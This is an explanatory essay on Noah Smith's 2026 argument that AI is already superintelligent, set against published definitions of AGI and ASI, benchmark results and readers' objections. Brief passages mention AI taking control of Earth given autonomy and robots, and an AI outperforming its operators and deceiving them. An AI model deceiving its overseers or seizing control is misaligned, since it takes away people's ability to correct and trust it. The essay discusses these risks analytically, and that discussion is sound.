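# Noah Smith's argument that artificial superintelligence is already here

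## What did Noah Smith claim in March 2026?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human intelligence. Definitions vary on how far and on how many tasks, but most debate about ASI has been about when it will arrive. In early March 2026, the American economist Noah Smith published an essay titled *Superintelligence is already here, today*. Smith argued that AI was already superintelligent because it combined roughly human-level reasoning with the speed, memory and breadth of a computer. He added that AI may never go far beyond people in judgement, taste and conversation, but would still transform science.

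Smith writes about economics for a general audience and does not work in AI, as he mentioned in *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025), three months before the essay. In *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, also from early March 2026, he calls Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, a personal friend. By his own account in *So, what is Noahpinion anyway?*, he studied physics in college, then was a doctoral student in economics at the University of Michigan, an assistant professor of finance at Stony Brook University and a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion. He left Bloomberg in late 2021 to write his newsletter, Noahpinion, full time. He describes the newsletter as explicitly techno-optimist. He expects new technology to matter more than most people realise, and usually, though not always, to do good.

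### What AI could do at the time

Smith had in mind large language models, which are programs that predict text. Developers train a model by running a vast amount of writing through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it is good at predicting what comes next. The trained model writes by making these predictions one after another, and further training turns it into a chatbot that answers questions.

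An agent is a language model set up to carry out a task over many steps. Software around the model gives it tools, such as web search or a place to run code, and feeds the results back to it. When asked for a program, a plain chatbot writes some code and stops, while an agent also runs the code, reads the error messages and tries again. *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith, 2026), a precursor to the March essay, describes an agent as a program that keeps applying AI until the task is complete.

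Agents were the big change that winter. Smith wrote in early March that they had become reliable only in the past few months. The research organisation METR estimates the length of software tasks a model can complete at a set success rate, measured by the hours a person would need. In late February, *AI 157 Burn the Boats* reported METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as 14.5 hours, though METR's own staff called the measurement noisy. In mathematics, Smith noted that AI could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and had solved some difficult open problems on its own. It still had no long-term memory and could not learn on the fly. In *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, a 24 March summary of progress and remaining limits, Kirgis (2026) called the moment a "meaningful inflection point".

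Smith's own confidence was rising too. On 13 February he wrote that people would lose their place as the most intelligent beings on Earth within a couple of years, and "arguably" had lost it already. Three weeks later he wrote that they had already lost it, without the "arguably".

### The argument, step by step

Smith does not number the steps of the argument, and the essay wanders a little. In logical order they run like this.

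1. The meaning of "intelligence" has moved. A hundred years ago, Smith supposes, the popular notion would have included fast calculation and a good memory. Then computers beat everyone at both. People decided that these abilities were powerful but narrow, and began to use the word for whatever machines still could not do: recognising patterns, reasoning logically, communicating in natural language.

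2. In the 2020s language models filled most of that gap. They read and write. They do mathematics and produce software, both of which Smith regards as languages with very formal rules. They pick out complex patterns in text and apply them. He puts their level at roughly that of people, and the words he uses for it are "well enough".

3. Computers, meanwhile, kept the superhuman memory, speed and processing power they had before. Smith's example is the four-colour theorem, by which four colours are always enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring regions match. It stumped mathematicians until the 1970s, when some of them worked out that they could prove it by checking a very large number of cases, and had a computer do the checking. A machine with no command of language had thus done a mental task that people could not, and the result was a real advance in mathematics.

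4. Language models now have both sets of abilities, and the two together do mental work that no person can do. An AI can go through an entire scientific literature in a few minutes and extract many of its basic conclusions. A person can be an expert in one or two complex subjects, an AI in all of them at once. An agent can work at a proof or a program without sleep, and it writes far faster than anyone. This is the combination argument, and Smith's conclusion that AI is already superintelligent rests on it.

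5. Being worse than people at some things does not disqualify AI. Its intelligence is "jagged", meaning far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others. But so is ours, if the comparison is with animals. Chimpanzees, Smith writes, have better working memory than people and are better at game theory (the study of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose). His pet rabbit tells sounds apart more finely than he can. Nobody concludes that people are not truly intelligent.

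Smith distinguishes his claim from the usual debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of mental tasks. He says most of that debate is about when AI will surpass people at every task, and he does not claim that this has happened. He grants that this may be the most important question for the economy, since it bears on whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still placed AGI in the future, and Smith does not dispute it. He objects that benchmarks such as ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam concentrate on things computers could not do in 2021. Such tests do not count the abilities that were already superhuman, and Smith thinks those abilities make the combination of old and new so powerful.

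In the combination argument, "memory" means holding and recalling huge amounts of information. Elsewhere in the same essay, Smith lists long-term memory among the things AI would still need before it could take control of the planet, and there he seems to mean retaining what it has learned from one task to the next. A system can have superhuman memory in the first sense and hardly any in the second, and the argument as he gives it relies only on the first.

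Smith also says that language models, and the reasoning and agents built on them, may be a "last mile" event, meaning that they supply the one part of a superhuman intelligence that only people could supply before. If so, AI's biggest advantages over the brain may always come from what computers could already do before 2022.

### Three further claims

The essay makes three more claims on top of this, and Smith holds them with very different degrees of confidence.

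Smith's most tentative claim is that AI may never get much better than people at the things people were best at in 2021. He gives this a "nonzero chance" and says he does not want to get sidetracked by it. People are highly specialised in a few mental tasks: extracting patterns from sparse data, combining them into intuition and judgement, and putting them into words. The ceiling hypothesis is that people are perhaps already close to the theoretical maximum at these tasks, in which case no machine can go far beyond them. Smith likes it because it would explain his observation that over the previous year AI had become much better at mathematics, coding and forecasting, while the ordinary chatbot did not seem much more intelligent. It would also explain why a great mathematician can be superhuman at mathematics but only sensible about everyday questions such as where to have lunch. Smith returned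 to the passage in July 2026 and still called the idea only a "possibility".

The combination argument does not depend on the ceiling hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is true, AI keeps its advantage in speed, memory and breadth. The result would be a superintelligence that does more work and reads more than anyone but is not much wiser than a thoughtful person. If the hypothesis is false, AI will also surpass people in judgement, making it easier to argue that it is superintelligent.

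Smith is far more confident about science, which takes up more than half of the essay. He starts with the Erdős problems, more than 1,000 questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, many of them obscure. According to a report he quotes, AI tools had helped mark about 100 of them as solved since October 2025. Most of that help was an enhanced literature search, but in at least two cases a language model had produced an original proof with little human input. Smith then cites Terence Tao, whom he describes as widely acknowledged to be the world's best mathematician. Tao's idea is that while people work in small groups on hard problems for months, AI can try 20 techniques on each of 1,000 problems and see which ones it can solve.

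Smith then argues that researchers' time is scarce. They spend it on what interests them or might make them famous, so they leave many dull or incremental advances unmade. A computer has no such preferences and, he writes, does not get bored, though he adds in a footnote, "Well, maybe." (The Asia Times reprint numbers his footnotes, which shows that this one belongs to the remark about boredom.) He argues that small results add up, citing China's innovation system as evidence, and that occasionally one turns out to matter a great deal. When mathematicians first came up with vectors, for example, nobody knew what they were good for.

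The other half of Smith's claim about science is that AI assists researchers. Tao compared its contribution to that of a junior co-author who is happy to do grunt work. In one project, a model found a serious flaw in a cryptography proof that human reviewers had missed. In biology, a project that connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. (Smith attributes this work to Google, but GPT-5 is OpenAI's model.) Smith acknowledges that none of these cases requires AI to reason better than a fairly smart person.

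Smith concedes that it is "not clear yet" whether AI is already supercharging science. Publications were up sharply, and scientists who used AI were producing much more, but a lot of the output looked like low-quality "slop" and might overwhelm peer review. Dishonest researchers could also get models to p-hack, trying one analysis after another until some result looks statistically significant. Smith still expects the benefit to be large, and he gives better science as the main reason for accepting the risks of superintelligence. New ideas had been getting harder to find, and humanity was not producing enough researchers to make up for it.

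Smith's third claim is a bet that AI could defeat humanity and take control of Earth today if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated supply chain for making more AI. He concedes that he might be wrong, doubts that he will still be wrong in three or four years, and calls the matter a sidetrack from his real point. In a footnote, he says he worries far more about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons than about an AI takeover.

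### What Smith added after readers commented

Smith added a section of updates in response to readers' comments. It somewhat shifts the emphasis of his argument about science from AI's ability to keep at tedious work, which the body of the essay stresses, to AI's breadth.

Marian Kechlibar, a reader who had studied algebra and number theory, brought up Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, but his proof depended on Gerhard Frey's observation that a counterexample would yield a peculiar kind of curve, which connected the problem to a distant part of mathematics. Kechlibar wrote that such connections are rare and productive, and that specialists miss them because they barely know the neighbouring subfields. Another reader, a theoretical physicist who signed as John C, described asking a GPT model whether a concept existed in other disciplines and getting a list of fields that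 each had a different name for it.

Smith connects both comments to the burden of knowledge, the growing time researchers need to learn what is already known before they can add to it. Someone who can barely keep up with solid-state physics has no time for plasma physics. He writes that AI "basically busts right through this wall" and that this alone should produce many new findings, with or without human involvement.

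Smith did not quote the second half of John C's comment. In it, the physicist wrote that new data tends to overwrite old data in current models, so they cannot keep learning from the world after training. Smith had named the same weakness in February.

The updates also cover social science, much of which is theory and data analysis and needs no laboratory. Smith quotes a roundup by Alexander Kustov, which describes scholars who had taken only hours to produce papers they considered publishable, and a project by the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott to generate 1,000 economics papers with AI. Smith thinks AI could change social science as radically as mathematics. He is less cheerful about this change, because somebody has to filter the flood of papers and social science was already bad at filtering. He expects science to become "very weird" in fields that have no physical experiments to check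 results against.

### Predictions that can be checked

Several of Smith's statements are definite enough to hold against later events. Some come with a date.

| Prediction | When | How firmly Smith put it |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes better than Terence Tao at mathematics | "eventually" | flatly |
| AI reaches superhuman reasoning in mathematics | "soon" | would be surprised if it did not |
| AI reaches superhuman reasoning in general | "soon" | it "may" |
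| Agents become far better at long tasks and at drawing insights from large literatures | a couple of years | "likely" |
| It becomes clear that AI has been a game-changer for science | a few months | "I think" |
| The same | a few years | "certainly" |
| AI does not get much better than the most thoughtful people at everyday judgement and taste | no date | a possibility |
| AI could take control of Earth, given autonomy, robots and an automated supply chain | by 2029 or 2030, if not already | a bet he might lose |

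The takeover bet is hard to test because it is about what AI could do under conditions that do not yet hold. The table omits the claim in the essay's title because its truth depends on what "superintelligent" means. Smith and a critic could agree on everything AI did in March 2026 and still disagree about whether it was superintelligent.

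## What counts as superintelligence, and do today's systems qualify?

Most earlier definitions of "superintelligence" are stricter than Smith's. They vary in how many tasks a machine has to master and whom it has to outperform.

### Definitions since 1965

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". By this definition, a machine that outdid everyone at everything except poetry would not qualify. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good expected such a machine to design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in machine ability.

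The same paper contains something close to Smith's combination argument. Good wrote that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people had more imagination. He expected the ultraintelligent machine to be an artificial neural network, fluent in ordinary language, with a conventional computer and a large information-retrieval system attached, since these would add little to the cost. He also guessed that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one for about twice the money. Good therefore saw only a short step from human-level to superhuman, but he did not call the fast computers of his own day ultraintelligent.

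The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. "Practically every" is slightly weaker than Good's "all". Companies and the scientific community perform tasks that no individual can, but Bostrom does not count them as superintelligences, because they are not intellects and because in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. His example is that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". A language model can hold such a conversation, so this example no longer counts against AI, but the requirement to be much smarter than the best humans in practically every field still does.

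*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarises the three forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at work that splits into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence does intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, just as people do things that other animals cannot. Most of Smith's examples look more like speed than quality, although he describes them as tasks "no human can do". For example, a person with several lifetimes could read a whole scientific literature, which an AI does in minutes.

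At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, replaced the single threshold with a grid. One side of the grid is performance, which they measure against adults who have the relevant skill:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
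- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

The other side is generality, which is either narrow or general. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow, while ASI must be both superhuman and general. A system is rated by the level it reaches on most tasks, so it may perform far better on a few. Morris and colleagues did not specify what share of tasks a system must pass. They expected it to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. The tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In 2023 they rated the leading chatbots Emerging and placed no system at Competent AGI, the level they thought closest to what most people mean by AGI.

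A jagged system is neither narrow nor fully general, so a scale with only those two categories is too coarse to describe it. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of classification criteria, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this criticism in 2025 and proposed five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

### Intelligence as a formula

Two AI researchers now at Google DeepMind, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to turn the whole idea into a number. In words, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An "agent" here is anything that acts, whether a program or a person. An environment is anything it can act in, such as a game or a puzzle. At each turn the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The formula is:

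$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. The sum, Υ, is a kind of average of the agent's performance across all these environments, with simpler ones counting more.

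Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests also rely on this principle when they expect people to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the mathematics.

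IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score on this measure because it could only play chess, which is one rather complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that only records which actions have worked would score higher. The formula also gives no credit for thinking quickly, which is awkward for Smith. Agent and environment take turns, so an agent that takes a year over each move does as well as one that answers in a millisecond. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and no particular score marks the start of superintelligence.

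### The highest bar

Legg and Hutter are also among the fourteen researchers who wrote the most demanding definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report released in June and since revised, uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" for one with superhuman abilities across "virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". To count as superhuman, a system has to outperform large groups of experts, not just the best individual.

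In their example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them in a tenth of the time or less. The example uses a fixed date because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without that limit, people could in principle match any ASI by first building an ASI and having it do the task.

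Genewein and colleagues also list the advantages of digital over biological intelligence. Most of them appear in Smith's argument too, namely faster input and output, faster processing, and a larger working memory. The paper also lists the ability of programs to be copied exactly and to share what they have learned. But Genewein and colleagues treat these advantages as reasons to expect AI to pass the human level, while Smith treats them as proof that it already has. They come closest to his view in a short remark that a system that only matched experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence. It would lie somewhere between their AGI and their ASI.

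They judge current models to be superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count even as AGI. They keep this judgment in the revised version, which also cites OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The table's verdict for Good's and Bostrom's definitions follows from Smith's own concession that people are still better than AI at some things.

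| Definition | Tasks covered | Compared with | Models of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | all intellectual activities | any person, however clever | do not qualify |
| Bostrom | practically every field, including wisdom and social skills | the best human brains | do not qualify |
| Legg and Hutter | every computable task, with most weight on simple ones | nobody; it is a continuous scale | no verdict, since the score is incomputable and has no threshold |
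| Morris and colleagues (ASI) | a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | everyone | do not qualify, though superhuman on some tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues (ASI) | virtually all tasks and domains | large, well-coordinated groups of experts | do not qualify |
| Smith | some mental tasks, on top of roughly human-level reasoning | any single person | qualify |

Smith's claim is true if a superintelligence is something that does some mental tasks no person can do, but not if it has to surpass people at virtually all tasks. Current systems don't meet the stricter definitions because the range of tasks at which they surpass people is too narrow. On single problems they come closer than the table suggests, since mathematicians had been unable to answer the Navier–Stokes question for decades.

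### Would a computer from 2021 qualify?

Taken alone, "mental tasks that no human can do" is too broad a standard. The computer used to prove the four-colour theorem met it in the 1970s, and by 2021 ordinary computers were routinely doing such tasks.

A 2021 computer had some abilities far beyond any person's, but Smith says it lacked the reasoning that language models have since supplied. So his standard for superintelligence requires both some superhuman abilities and reasoning at roughly the human level.

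Few of the people who have defined these terms would disagree with Smith about the 2021 computer. Morris and colleagues class calculator software as "No AI". Legg and Hutter note that trying a vast number of possible solutions may eventually solve a problem without much intelligence. They also argue that knowledge, such as that in a library, counts toward intelligence only if something can use it effectively.

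This answer makes the whole claim depend on the reasoning part, though, and Smith is vague about how good the reasoning has to be. If "roughly human-level" means the median level on most cognitive tasks, it is what Genewein and colleagues call AGI. Smith's claim would then presuppose that AGI has arrived, a question he wanted to set aside. If it means human-level on the tasks that language models happen to be good at, the claim is easier to defend but much weaker, and it is less clear why such a system should be called superintelligent, a term Bostrom reserved for something better than people at nearly everything.

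### The case that AGI has already arrived

A month before Smith's essay, four academics argued for the stronger reading in a *Nature* commentary titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded that it does. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had suggested that the best language models were already AGI because they could discuss and do so many different things. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough unless a model is also reliably correct.

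Chen and colleagues tried to show depth as well as breadth. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They say there is no sharp line between systems that have it and systems that don't, but there are clear cases on both sides. People have it, while a pocket calculator doesn't, "despite superhuman ability at calculations", as they are quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues think conversation and problem-solving should count as evidence of intelligence in machines, since people judge one another's intelligence that way, without looking inside anyone's head.

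Chen and colleagues use three grades of evidence, according to Erika Johnson, who reported on their commentary for the University of California. At the level of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation, a system needs basic literacy and adequate conversation. At the expert level it needs gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. At the superhuman level it needs revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the expert level, and they saw no reason to require more, because hardly any person makes revolutionary discoveries. Other researchers at their university had found in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual people.

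Much of the commentary answers objections, usually by asking whether anyone would hold the same failing against a person:

- Models make things up. So do people, who have false memories and often assert them with confidence.
- Models have no bodies. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.
- Models act only when someone asks them to. So did the Oracle of Delphi, and an oracle whose answers were always accurate would count as intelligent.
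- Models need far more data than a child does. A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

This supports Smith on the reasoning part of his standard, but not on the rest. Chen told Johnson that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence, and the four claim only general intelligence. They think general intelligence may produce speed and efficiency but isn't defined by them, whereas Smith's superintelligence consists largely of speed, memory and breadth.

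### What philosophers replied

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. He argued that a table large enough to list a suitable reply to every possible typed message would pass any test conducted by keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin grants that people infer one another's intelligence from behaviour, but they do so knowing that the other person has a similar brain and is not secretly looking up the answers. People lack that knowledge about a computer, so he thinks asking for more evidence is not bias.

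If Maudlin is right, Smith can't call today's systems intelligent, but most of his argument still stands. His expectations for science depend only on what AI can do, and a system that proves new theorems has proved them whether or not it is intelligent. Morris and colleagues similarly define AGI by capabilities rather than the processes behind them, because what a machine can do is easier to measure and matters more for its effects.

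Other commenters objected to particular steps in the argument. Will Conner found it plausible that general intelligence requires carrying knowledge from one domain to another, forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. Conner thought the remark about the Oracle of Delphi was far too quick a reply. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues change their definition of AGI, first measuring it by the tasks humans can do, then calling it an anthropocentric bias to ask for the tasks that involve a body. Elisa Freschi objected to comparing a model's errors to human false memories, arguing that models make a completely different type of mistake. Martin Peterson, however, found the article convincing.

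Kenny Easwaran questioned the word "general". Alan Turing showed that one computing machine can do anything that any other such machine can do, given the right instructions, but Easwaran doubts that Turing would have said the same about intelligence. The blog post *Turing cycles* draws a similar conclusion from the history of intelligence testing. It describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of related abilities and answers the question in *Nature* with yes in one sense and no in another. That is a problem for Chen and colleagues, who want a plain yes, but it suits Smith better because he already regards both people and machines as jagged. Still, if intelligence is a bag of separate abilities, calling a system "superintelligent" conveys very little without a list of which abilities are superhuman.

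### What the tests measure

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten equally weighted domains based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological account of how human mental abilities divide up: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes its profile as strong in knowledge-intensive areas but critically deficient in basic functions such as long-term memory storage.

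This benchmark includes speed and working memory, so Smith's complaint that AGI benchmarks concentrate on what computers could not do in 2021 is not quite true of it. But its scoring hides the kind of superintelligence he describes, because a system gets full marks in a domain for matching a well-educated adult. A system that reads a million times faster than a person gets no more points for speed than one that reads slightly faster, and the extra speed cannot make up for a poor memory.

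Smith named Humanity's Last Exam in his complaint, but it is a poor example. The exam tests reasoning across many disciplines, and an expert in one or two of them would struggle with the rest. Smith himself lists being expert in everything at once as a superhuman ability. Scores have risen very quickly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025), which introduced the test, reported a best result of 8% on the full set of questions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The exam's makers have also issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reported 68% for Claude Opus 5.5.

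Dates for AGI, such as the Metaculus forecast that Smith cited, depend heavily on how the question is worded. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys from before the advances of 2026 in which the median year for unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. The forecast in the same surveys for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same question, did not reach even odds until 2116, 69 years later.

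There is also no agreed test for the strict definitions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing efforts miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people, and it proposes a new taxonomy of human cognition to use in testing. It would therefore be hard to prove that AI had surpassed people at virtually all tasks, even if it had.

### The argument over the word

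Several Noahpinion readers objected more to Smith's use of the word "superintelligence" than to his argument. One accepted that decent reasoning combined with a computer's memory and speed beats any person at whole categories of work, but called the label "rhetorically fun and strategically risky". This reader wrote that it starts a quarrel about semantics when the real question is what to do about autonomy and self-improvement. Another thought that whether ASI had arrived was beside the point, and wanted people to watch whether AI systems gain sustained autonomy, the capacity to modify themselves, and economic leverage without human oversight. A third wrote that people usually use "superintelligence" to mean a flexible intelligence more powerful than ours, not a jagged system that is well below human level at many common-sense tasks.

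They have a point, because the word is associated with warnings about existential risk. Morris and colleagues expect most of these concerns to arise at the Exceptional and ASI levels, where an AI that outperforms its operators across a broad range of tasks might deceive them. Most of the warnings were about a system that does not exist yet, but someone who reads that superintelligence arrived in March 2026, and sees that nothing terrible followed, could easily conclude that they were mistaken. Smith does not draw that conclusion himself, and he separately lists what AI would still need before it could take control of the planet.

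One reader asked why a scientist would still be working at all if AI were truly superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues considered a similar definition, under which AI is superintelligent once a large group of people working with it achieves no more than it does alone. They rejected this definition because it might be much harder to meet than their own, and because even a system that met it would need people to get results from it that people find worthwhile.

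Smith would reply to complaints about the word "superintelligence" that people keep raising the standard, and he can cite real examples. Morris and colleagues observe that modern language models pass some versions of the Turing test, and conclude that the test is insufficient. Between 2023 and 2026, Google DeepMind raised its standard for ASI from outperforming every individual to outperforming large groups of experts, and Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers. However, Genewein and colleagues give a reason for the higher standard that is unrelated to recent progress. One AI can run as millions of copies at once, so it is hard to define a fair comparison with a single person.

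Definitions of AGI can also be financial. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that brings in $100 billion for OpenAI. Aguilera Briones argues that more evidence about what AI can do will not end the disagreement, because the competing definitions measure different things. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks, and checked it against several families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the definitions based purely on task performance supported it.

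People may also move a bar for a good reason, when they discover that a test measured less than they had supposed. Chess once looked like a test of intelligence, and then Deep Blue won at chess and could do nothing else. The charge of moving the bar also fits AGI better than ASI. Good knew in 1965 that computers calculated faster and more accurately than people, and he still required a machine to surpass people at everything. In 1998 Bostrom considered feats beyond any individual and ruled that they were not enough. Neither bar has moved since, and the models of December 2026 do not clear either of them.

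## Does human-level reasoning plus a computer's speed and memory make a superintelligence?

By Smith's definition, a system can be superintelligent without surpassing people at everything. He still has to show that roughly human-level reasoning and a computer's powers amount to much more together than they do apart. As premises and a conclusion, the combination argument runs like this:

- AI reasons roughly as well as people do.
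- AI has the speed, memory and breadth of a computer.
- A single system can use all of these on the same task.
- The result is mental work that no person can do.
- So AI is superintelligent.

The conclusion follows only if we define superintelligence as loosely as Smith does. Some of the facts that the argument's premises depend on have changed since March.

### What the argument needs

The standard for Smith's "well enough" depends on the job. A chatbot only needs to be right most of the time, because its user can discard a bad answer and ask again. An agent that works alone for a day makes a long series of decisions, many of which build on earlier ones, so it has to be right nearly always.

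AI reasoning is now good enough on short, self-contained problems. By the autumn this was true even of the ARC-AGI tests that Smith had complained about. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a version that tests how well a system explores and solves unfamiliar environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said the model used its actions more efficiently than the foundation's human baseline on 96% of the levels.

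The premise that a language model has a computer's memory is weaker than it sounds. A language model recalls facts by predicting text, so when it lacks a fact it can produce a plausible falsehood, whereas an ordinary database would return nothing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures this with factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. In other words, it measures how often a model guesses when it should have declined to answer.

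The rates vary widely. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). A model can know a lot and still have a high rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but its net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) was only 46. That implies it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, because it gave far fewer wrong answers.

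So a model can know more than any person and still be a poor judge of what it knows. This counts against the claim that AI is an expert in every subject at once, since people rely on experts partly to say when they can't answer a question. But the spread from 4% to 59% suggests that developers can do a lot to improve this judgment, and an agent that can look up facts has less need to recall them.

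Working memory is also limited. A Noahpinion reader who used Anthropic's coding agent said it eventually fills its working memory and has to compress the project's history, which loses detail and leads to errors. This reader expected larger memories or better compression to solve the problem. Another replied that compression was "the crux of everything", because brains can decide what to keep and current AI cannot.

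### The argument at its strongest

Smith's best examples are reading an entire literature in minutes, being expert in many fields at once, and working without rest. A sceptic could argue that a big enough team of people does all of this too, but an AI's breadth is more than a faster version of what the team has. Specialists on a team have to talk to one another to combine their knowledge, and they can easily miss a connection between two distant fields if none of them knows both. An AI that knows both can at least look for the connection.

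Smith could have made his case even stronger, because he uses only about half of the six advantages of digital intelligence that Genewein and colleagues list.

| Advantage | Does Smith use it? | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output | yes | a model can take in several books in seconds |
| Faster processing | yes | more reasoning in the same time, in sequence or in parallel |
| Larger working memory and more memorisation | yes | models have already memorised large parts of the internet |
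| Independence from any one machine | no | an AI can move to a faster or more efficient computer |
| Exact copying | no | any number of workers with the same skills and memories |
| Sharing of experience | no | many copies can learn from what one has done |

All six grow with computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, the world could run more than eight billion copies of an AI system for every one it can run today.

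The last advantage in the table, that copies can share what they have learned, is still mostly potential because current models are bad at learning from their work. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether AI improves with experience, and the first results suggested that it struggles to.

Genewein and colleagues also discuss a more basic worry raised by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. People take in and give out information much more slowly than their brains process it. Lawrence argues that this bottleneck forces them to build deep models of the world and of each other, and to think in abstractions. A machine that can take in everything has less need for abstractions and might never form good ones. If so, the speed and breadth that Smith adds to human-level reasoning could weaken that reasoning. Genewein and colleagues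 reply that models trained on human writing seem to learn human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they consider it unclear whether this is enough.

### A long task with one weak step

Suppose that a task has twenty steps and that one failure ruins the whole. An agent succeeds 99% of the time at nineteen of the steps and 60% of the time at the other, which might be deciding which of several results is worth pursuing. If failures at different steps are independent, the chance of finishing the task is the product of the twenty chances:

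$$0.99^{19} \times 0.60 \approx 0.83 \times 0.60 \approx 0.50$$

The agent is excellent at nineteen of the twenty steps in each job, but it still fails half of its jobs. Perfecting those nineteen steps would raise its success rate only to 60%. Working faster doesn't improve the odds of completing any single job, and a better memory helps only if the agent does the weak step badly because it lacks memory.

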